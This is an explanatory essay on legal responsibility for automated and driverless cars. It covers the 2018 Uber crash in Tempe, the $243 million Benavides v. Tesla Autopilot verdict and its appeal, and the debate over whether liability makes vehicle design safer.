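Software cannot pay a fine, so a rule like Florida's still needs a company that can be held responsible. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of such violations.

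Under these rules, injured people can still sue the companies involved. A company that makes and runs its own driverless cars has no supervisor to share the blame with, so it has a strong incentive to prevent every kind of error. Texas's wording may be harder to apply if Tesla's customers add their own cars to its driverless fleet, because the customer would own the car while Tesla controlled the software.

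### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was trying to build a driverless car, but this one had a safety driver, whose job resembled that of a Level 2 driver. The safety driver's phone was streaming a television programme, and the NTSB found that she had spent about a third of the trip looking down toward it.

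Uber had given the driver very little help. The car first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and could not classify anyone away from a crossing as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving and programmed a one-second delay before any hard braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car alerted the driver 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg. Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

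In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. When Awad and colleagues published their study in early 2020, the driver's case was still unresolved, and they noted that the press had focused on her distraction. Later that year Arizona prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

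The accusation against Uber's safety driver had some basis, because watching the road was her job and the NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the NTSB also blamed Uber for overseeing its drivers poorly and failing to guard against complacency. She was at fault, but she also served as a moral crumple zone because only she faced criminal charges for a failure she shared with her employer.

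Prosecuting the safety driver gives the company little reason to improve its monitoring. Uber had other reasons to improve it, including a settlement with Herzberg's family, but the criminal case put pressure only on the driver, who had the least say over how the car worked.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 a man was driving his Tesla Model S on an unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The system's cruise control was limited to 45 mph there, but he was pressing the accelerator and travelling at 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went past a stop sign, crossed a T-junction and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which hit Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were beside it. She died, and he survived with serious injuries.

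The driver was controlling the speed with the accelerator while the car steered, and the two sides disputed whether pressing the pedal had also switched off automatic braking. Much of the other evidence appears in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The driver accepted that it was his job to watch for stop signs, and said he had believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

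The evidence against Tesla concerned what the company and its car could have known:

- Autopilot had locked the driver out for inattention 23 times in three months, once on the trip that ended in the crash. He often got around a lockout by pulling over, putting the car in park and starting again.
- The manual said that Autopilot's steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on roads like this one.
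- The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but sounded no alarm and did not brake. A visual alert appeared about 1.65 seconds before the crash, when Autopilot switched itself off.

Tesla argued that the driver alone had caused the crash. The victims' experts admitted that people also drop their phones in cars without Autopilot, and that nobody could be sure this driver would have behaved differently in one. Tesla (2025) later argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash. The victims' lawyers replied that General Motors was already using maps to keep Super Cruise off unsuitable roads.

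Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to trial. Under Florida law, a defect can be a legal cause of an injury even if it is not the only or main cause. She also rejected Tesla's argument that it had no duty to warn of an obvious danger. She thought reasonable people could disagree about whether relying on Autopilot to avoid a crash was as obviously dangerous as driving without looking.

On August 1, 2025, the jury found the driver 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. It concluded that the technology had enabled the driver to look away and then failed to warn him, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash*. Hanson Bridgett, a law firm, gives the total compensation for each side of the case, and Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share:

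| | Jury's total | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $242.6 million |

The driver was not a defendant and will not pay the other $86.4 million under this verdict (The Express Tribune, 2025). He had settled with the victims separately, and Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

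The jury in Benavides held the driver twice as responsible as Tesla, which fits the blame experiments. Awad and colleagues had worried that juries would go too easy on the makers of automated cars, but the punitive damages suggest the opposite. One trial can't settle whether juries are too lenient. Tesla won an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking, and Benavides was the first such trial with a victim from outside the car, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

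The verdict is not final. Bloom upheld it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In September, the victims' side replied that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot's name and marketing misled the driver (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw the verdict out (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

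The punitive damages may be easier to challenge than the finding of fault. Tesla cites a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, and says the evidence in that case was materially identical. It also argues that Florida caps punitive damages at three times the compensation Tesla itself must pay. The cap would cut the punitive award from $200 million to about $128 million, and Tesla's total to about $170 million. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least apply the cap, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

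### Whether liability improves the design

Business groups argue in the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that the $243 million verdict against Tesla will make cars less safe. They say Tesla is being held liable for offering one safety technology without adding others, and that carmakers will respond by leaving such technologies out. But an association of plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that liability gives companies a reason to build safer products, according to Curley's *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (2026).

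The business groups' argument would be stronger if the case were only about emergency braking. They fairly point out that a car designed to brake for objects outside its lane may also brake when nothing is there. But the crash data don't show that Level 2 steering prevents many crashes, so it is unclear how much safety drivers would lose if makers restricted it.

Makers can also respond without abandoning the technology. Two of the three alleged defects concerned where Tesla let people use Autopilot and how it checked their attention. A maker could limit the system to suitable roads, monitor the driver's eyes and keep a lockout in force even after the driver parks. The research on disengagement would justify these changes anyway.

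Companies can infer from the size of a $200 million penalty that monitoring matters, but not how many seconds a driver may look away or how long a lockout should last. Awad and colleagues preferred national rules to standards set by juries, and such rules could at least specify these times.

Liability can also discourage companies from keeping records. The 23 lockouts were powerful evidence because the car had logged them. A maker that recorded less would face less evidence in court, unless the law required it to keep the data, as German law does for takeover requests.

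A Florida Senate bill to limit manufacturers' liability for advanced driving systems stalled in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again, according to ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).
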